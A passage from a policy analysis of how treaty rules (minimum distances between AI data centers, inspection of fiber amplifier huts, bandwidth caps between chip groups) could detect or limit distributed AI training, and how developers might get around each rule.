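Industry opinion has moved in the same direction. In *Multi-Datacenter Training*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) expected delay to become the main limit in the long run, because laying extra fiber in an open trench is cheap but the speed of light is fixed. They thought standard synchronous training would struggle with the 43-millisecond round trip between the US coasts. Two years later, at a webinar summarized by Cignal AI, a Cisco speaker reported that the largest cloud companies no longer see distance as the constraint, because protocols have improved and failures are signaled faster. This is weaker evidence than Nvidia's measurement, since the speaker gave no figure for how far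 a cluster could stretch and Cisco sells the equipment.

*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) argues, however, that training across a wide-area network can't stay close to fully synchronous. The links it describes are long, low in capacity, and unequal in the two directions. A developer with a dedicated fiber route would have only the problem of distance.

Low-communication training removes even the limit that delay puts on the distance between sites. In the MIRI paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulates training over 100 Mbit/s home internet connections with a 100-millisecond delay and finds that the delay has no significant effect. In one configuration, each site trains a model of 160 billion parameters and compresses its updates by a factor of 150. Sending one update at 16 bits per parameter would take almost three minutes,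 so an extra tenth of a second makes no difference. If the 100 milliseconds are a round trip, they correspond to about 10,000 km of cable.

Distance does make it harder to split a single copy of a model across sites, because the GPUs sharing that copy have to exchange data constantly. Nvidia kept the most demanding kinds of splitting inside each data center. Distant sites therefore work best if each can hold a whole copy of the model. For Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 1,800 H100s. A minimum distance combined with a cap of a few hundred chips per site would be a real obstacle to that run, mostly because of the cap.

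### What distance guarantees an amplifier site

A minimum-distance rule meant to make links visible needs to set a distance longer than the longest cable that can work without an amplifier site. The cable between two sites can't be shorter than the straight line between them, so sites 130 km apart need at least 130 km of fiber.

Real cable routes are longer than the straight-line distance between sites, which helps the rule. With the 25% that Epoch AI allows for bends, two sites only 96 km apart would need 120 km of cable. The last column of the table applies the same allowance to each technique.

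| Equipment | Longest cable without an amplifier site | Distance on the map, with 25% for bends |
|---|---|---|
| Glass, ordinary modules, amplifiers at the ends | 120 km | 96 km |
| Glass, with a modest Raman module | about 140 km | about 115 km |
| Hollow-core, full capacity (2026 trial) | 206.5 km | 165 km |
| Hollow-core, reduced capacity (2025) | 301.7 km | 240 km |
| Glass, Raman at both ends and a remotely pumped amplifier | 350 to 400 km | 280 to 320 km |
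| Hollow-core at the record loss of 0.040 dB/km (on paper) | about 700 km | about 560 km |

The last row assumes that the cable could lose about 31 dB of light, including 2 dB in the joints, which is probably what the 206.5 km trial cable lost. Nobody has made a cable of that quality in such lengths.

To guarantee that a link needs an amplifier site, a rule has to use the middle column, because a builder could pay for a straighter route to avoid one. The right distance also depends on the link capacity that concerns the drafters. A minimum of about 150 km would be enough to catch petabit links on glass fiber, since a modest Raman module reaches about 140 km. Catching a link for low-communication training, which might need only a few fiber pairs, would require a minimum of more than 400 km.

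Any fixed minimum distance will become outdated. A 150 km rule written in 2025 would have looked safe for high-capacity links, but the 206.5 km trial in June 2026 would have made it obsolete. The book's treaty draft gives an international body the power to revise its chip thresholds, and a distance rule would need the same arrangement. But data centers can't move when the required distance changes, so sites that complied with the old rule would either keep an exemption or count as one facility.

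Guaranteeing one amplifier site per link also does little to help detection, because an inspector with a 20% chance of noticing each new site would have only a 20% chance of noticing the link. Longer minimum distances improve the odds but leave room for fewer AI sites. The next table gives estimates of how many AI sites would fit in the contiguous United States in a regular triangular pattern, with an allowance for sites along the coasts and borders.

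| Minimum distance | AI sites that would fit | Amplifier sites between neighbors, 100 km spans | Amplifier sites between neighbors, 206.5 km spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | about 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 km | about 170 | 2 | 1 |
| 500 km | about 50 | 4 | 2 |
| 1,000 km | about 16 | 9 | 4 |

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, most of them in the United States. A 250 km rule could in theory accommodate that many if companies could choose every site from scratch and build in deserts and mountains, but a 500 km rule could not. Huts therefore become good evidence at roughly the distances where the rule starts to limit how many data centers can be built.

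### How developers could get around the rule

If the minimum distance is shorter than the reach of an unamplified cable, permitted sites can form a chain. Under a 100 km rule, eleven AI sites in a row could cover 1,000 km, with each link short enough to run on ordinary optical modules. Each data center would amplify or regenerate the light before sending it on, so the route would need no amplifier huts. Regenerating all 120 fiber pairs of a 6 Pbit/s link would take about 460 kilowatts, or 0.15% of the power of a 300-megawatt site.

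A longer minimum distance closes that gap between neighboring AI sites, but the rule would apply only to AI sites. An ordinary data center, a telephone exchange or a rented room in an office building could hold the amplifiers instead. A 150 km link needs only one such room near the middle. The drafters could extend the rule to any building with optical amplifiers, but it would then cover the whole telephone network.

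A developer could also lease fiber on an existing route, where the amplifier sites are decades old. The rule guarantees that the link passes through at least one amplifier site, but not that anyone builds a new one.

The rule might even make the inspector's job harder. Companies have legitimate reasons to connect their data centers, such as copying data between them. If the rule pushed permitted sites apart, those connections would be longer and need more huts, and a secret link would be easier to miss among them.

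### What the rule would cost

Many AI sites are already closer together than any useful minimum distance. Patel and colleagues described three Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, about 15 miles (24 km) from each other, with a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away in Lincoln. They expected the four to form one training cluster of about a gigawatt by 2026. Epoch AI lists seven large AI data centers in Ohio, which is too small for seven sites to all be more than about 180 km apart.

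A treaty could exempt existing sites from a minimum-distance rule, but developers could link those sites without amplifier huts more easily than any others. Without an exemption, a company like Google would have to close sites, shrink them or accept that they count as one. Most proposed agreements would need a cap too low to allow a gigawatt-scale facility, so counting the sites as one would probably mean shrinking them.

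A minimum-distance rule would also limit developers' access to electricity. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that shortages of power and cooling are already forcing the largest clusters beyond single data centers. Developers would spread out somewhat without any rule, but they choose places with spare power, and those places are often close together. Epoch AI says many new sites cluster near major power infrastructure and fiber networks. In Epoch AI's 23-site example, a 250 km rule would leave only one or two of the six neighboring sites in northern Illinois and southern Wisconsin.

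Users would hardly notice the rule, because moving a data center 500 km farther away adds about 5 milliseconds to a round trip, and a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer. If the rule covered data centers that mix AI chips with other computers, it would be a greater burden on ordinary cloud services that keep identical copies of a database in neighboring buildings.

### Counting nearby sites as one facility

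A treaty could use a short distance for the more modest purpose of stopping a company from dividing one campus into several "sites" on paper. Epoch AI uses a rule like this for its own database. It treats buildings as one data center if they are near each other and share an owner or operator, whether or not they are networked. Its rule of thumb for "near" is less than 10 km.

The main advantage of a minimum-distance rule is that an inspector can check it with a map and the ownership records, without having to find a cable. The rule also covers the short links that amplifier huts can't reveal, and it would give the co-location test in the treaty drafts a numerical threshold, which the test lacks.

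Drafters would have to choose the radius carefully. At 10 km, Google's four sites around Omaha would remain separate. At 100 km, they would count as one, but the rule would also merge many sites that have never worked together. A rule that merges every pair within 100 km could also join sites that are much farther apart. If A is 80 km from B, and B is 80 km from C, A and C would be in the same facility even if they are 160 km apart, and a row of sites could count as a single facility several states long. It would be cleaner to add up all the chips that one owner has inside any circle of a given radius and apply the cap to that total.

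Ownership is the weaker half of the test. Two companies can rent neighboring data halls and train a model together, and a developer can spread its chips among subsidiaries. Meta's fiber subsidiary, Middle Mile Infrastructure, was fairly easy to trace through state filings, but a company that wanted to hide its ownership could make it harder to trace. The rule also doesn't cover a pair of sites just outside the radius.

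### Limiting bandwidth between sites

A limit on data passing between groups of chips applies equally at 1 km and at 1,000 km. MIRI illustrates the case for such a limit with a model of 671 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, its gradient is 1.34 terabytes, and each copy of the model has to send and receive that much in every step, or about 270 gigabytes per second with ten-second steps. A rack of 72 GPUs that only answers users' questions would produce at most about 720,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or 1.4 megabytes per second. Training therefore needs nearly 200,000 times as much bandwidth, and a limit anywhere between those rates would stop it without inconveniencing users.

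In 2024, Scher and Thiergart suggested giving groups of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would need physical access to the data center but wouldn't have to see anybody's code. MIRI put a reasonable ceiling at 1 to 10 Mbit/s between machines in its 2026 prototype, and a hard limit of 8 Mbit/s kept its test training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. An engineering team would need a few weeks to install software for monitoring and limiting traffic. The software measures only how much data passes, so it reveals little about a company's models or customers.

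MIRI lists serious objections to its own proposal:

- The prototype runs on the operator's machines, so an operator could easily falsify the readings. A secure version would need tamper-resistant hardware.
- Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, with comparatively little gradient traffic. Methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's parameters also send less.
- Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the limit briefly, so the rules would need an exception, and a cheater might abuse it.
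- The limit does nothing about training that fits inside one group of chips.

A developer could also accept the limit and train more slowly. MIRI thinks this is a minor problem, since a sensible limit would make training about 100 times slower.

Rahman uses simulations to test how far low-communication methods can get around such limits. The simulated developer has up to two years and hides chips at many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s. Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the size at which the MIRI draft bans training, would take 34 sites with 100 Mbit/s connections and about $31 million of hardware. With 10 Mbit/s connections, the same run would take 3,082 sites and $2.8 billion of hardware.

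A limit close to what MIRI's prototype suggests would raise the cost about 90 times. Rahman still rates bandwidth caps among the weakest countermeasures, because nobody could impose them on a site they hadn't found. A developer can buy home broadband for a hidden site, and governments can't audit every customer. Monitoring internet traffic wouldn't help much either, because the training would need less than 40 Mbit/s per site, which is below the average American upload speed, and the developer could encrypt the traffic and disguise its timing. The two MIRI papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, since bandwidth limits can work at a declared data center where inspectors control the connections but are close to useless at a secret one.

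The simulations extrapolate far beyond the available experiments. Rahman fitted the efficiency losses to experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies, and some scenarios go hundreds of times beyond that. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters and used about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a twentieth of 10<sup>25</sup>. The cost estimates could be much too high or too low, but the cheaper runs would become unaffordable only if the developer did several times worse than predicted.

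MIRI has already changed its draft treaty in response. The old definition measured groups of chips by computing speed, so a developer could stay under the limit with 50 older A100s, which are slow but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The definition's 25 Gbit/s test wouldn't catch the sites in Rahman's scenarios, because their connections are 250 times slower.

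A minimum distance between large sites wouldn't catch them either, nor would a search for amplifier huts, since the traffic would go over the public internet. Rahman puts more trust in tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, and limiting the memory and computing power of unregistered hardware. One chip-tracking method uses distance in a more promising way. A chip answers coded messages from servers at known places. Because the answer can't travel faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. If most AI chips had this feature, a government could locate the sites without inferring anything from the fiber between them.

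Inspectors could also measure traffic where it leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence at the connection between a data center's clusters and the outside world, instead of at each chip. All declared traffic has to pass that point, whatever the distance to the other site. The proposal explicitly leaves out undeclared computing, so it would miss an undeclared second cable.

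### Opening amplifier sites to inspection

Governments could require operators to declare their amplifier sites and let inspectors in. No published proposal seems to include this, but nuclear inspections offer a model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear facilities against the designs their owners declared, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for hidden rooms in AI data centers. At an amplifier site, the declaration would list the cables, the connected fiber pairs and the companies that rent space.

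| What an inspector could check in a hut | What would stay unseen |
|---|---|
| How many fiber pairs have amplifiers | Where each pair begins and ends |
| How many wavelengths each pair carries, and how wide they are | The exact data rate, and the data |
| How many strands pass through without amplification | What those strands do farther along the route |
| Who rents each rack, according to the operator | Who uses the fiber behind that company name |
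| Power and cooling equipment | Whether the traffic is training or anything else |

The number of fiber pairs would be the most useful figure, because nobody can judge it reliably from outside the hut. The inspector couldn't determine the exact data rate from the amplifiers, because transmitters can pack different numbers of bits into each symbol. At 8 bits per symbol, 120 full pairs would carry about 6 Pbit/s, and at 4 bits about 3 Pbit/s. Either rate is far more than most companies need.

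The purpose of the link would be much harder to establish. Training traffic comes in bursts, but a modern long-distance transmitter sends a steady stream of symbols and fills any gaps in the data with meaningless ones. An inspector monitoring the power levels would see the same readings whether the link was carrying training traffic, backups or no data. Decoding the signal would require a receiver for each wavelength, and most operators would encrypt anything they cared about.

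If the United States has about 3,200 amplifier sites, 15 teams each visiting one site per working day could see all of them in a year. Getting access would be harder, because the same huts carry traffic for banks, hospitals and government departments. A foreign inspector standing beside the fiber could attach a tap or note which cables an enemy should cut. Few governments would open their whole telephone network for an AI agreement.

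A narrower version would cover only the fiber that leaves declared AI sites. The operator would state how many fiber pairs leave the building, which route they take and where they end. Inspectors, accompanied by the host government's staff, would count the pairs at the data center wall and again at one or two huts along the route. Suppose 200 pairs leave the building but the first hut amplifies only 120. The operator would have to explain where the other 80 go. The explanation may be innocent, since they could be spares or could end in the same town.

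That method starts from a data center inspectors already know about. If the link led to a hidden site, they might find strands that leave the declared route at a hut and continue to an address the operator can't account for.
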